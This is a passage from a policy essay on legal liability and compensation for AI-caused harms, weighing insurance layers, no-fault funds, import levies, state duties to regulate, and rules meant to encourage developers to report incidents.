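Tran reports that insurers at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, have begun to cover losses from AI errors. They can price incidents such as the break-in at the hospital, where the victims are known and someone can add up the bills. They can't price a failure that shuts down power grids in several countries, because nobody can estimate its probability or cost. The usual answer is to add layers of cover, as the United States did for nuclear plants in 1957. Operators bought between $50 million and $65 million of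 private insurance, and the government guaranteed further compensation. As with the nuclear conventions, victims would bear any loss above the top layer.

Tran also considers no-fault schemes like those that Covax, the international vaccine program, set up for people injured by COVID-19 vaccines. Claimants did not have to prove a manufacturer's negligence, and the schemes could reach people in countries without well-functioning courts. The objection is mainly that a tax-funded scheme for AI would make the public pay for harm caused by products that companies develop largely for profit, whereas vaccination protects the public. Companies might also take less care if the public covered their losses. A levy on the industry would avoid using tax money. To preserve the incentive to take care, each company could pay the first part of every loss itself, along with the whole penalty for staying silent.

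Competition between the United States and China is a harder problem. Tran expects it to make agreement on liability difficult, since each has reasons to protect its developers and to distrust the other's disclosures. However, a fund might not need either country as a member if buyers of AI services paid for it, as oil importers pay for the oil funds. Countries that mostly buy AI services could charge a levy on sales within their borders. If those sales came to €50 billion a year, a 0.1% levy would raise €50 million, enough for 125 incidents as expensive as the hospital's. The developers' home governments might retaliate with trade measures, and the fund would still need evidence that an AI agent had caused the harm.

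Some lawyers would rather put duties on states. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges governments to regulate AI because of the risk of human extinction. They base this on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delay when the possible harm is irreversible, though they acknowledge that scholars still debate the principle's exact content. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. A clear duty to regulate would give Portugal a firmer basis for a claim than a disputed standard of due diligence. It would also give governments another reason not to report an accident, since the report could reveal that they had not regulated.

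Stone wants the law to require AI companies to disclose incidents, because otherwise governments depend on a company's willingness to tell them. This duty makes silence riskier for companies without changing what victims can claim. But a regulator often cannot know what a company has failed to report. Outside inspection of the logs would help, but searching petabytes of them would be expensive, and inspectors would also see customers' private data.

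The remaining proposal is not to treat a prompt notice as an admission. In the example above, suppose that a court could not accept the notice as evidence of fault or a defect, and that a victim's chance of winning after a warning fell from 60% to 40%. A warning would then cost the developer 32, and the penalty for silence needed to make warning the cheaper choice would fall from 100 to about 47.

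The rule would leave victims worse off when the developer would have warned them anyway. They would suffer harm of 80 and recover 32 on average instead of 48, a loss of 16. When the rule persuaded a developer to warn them, they would gain 34, because their uncompensated loss would fall from 82 to 48. On these numbers, victims benefit overall if the rule persuades an otherwise silent developer to warn them in more than about a third of incidents. Nobody knows the real share, which would depend on the size of the penalty.

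A narrower rule would weaken victims' cases less. Courts could let victims use the notice to prove which company was involved and what its agent did, but not to prove that the company was careless. Once developers discovered an incident, they would have to preserve the logs, which victims could obtain under the usual disclosure rules. A company that had ignored its own employees' warnings could still lose in court.
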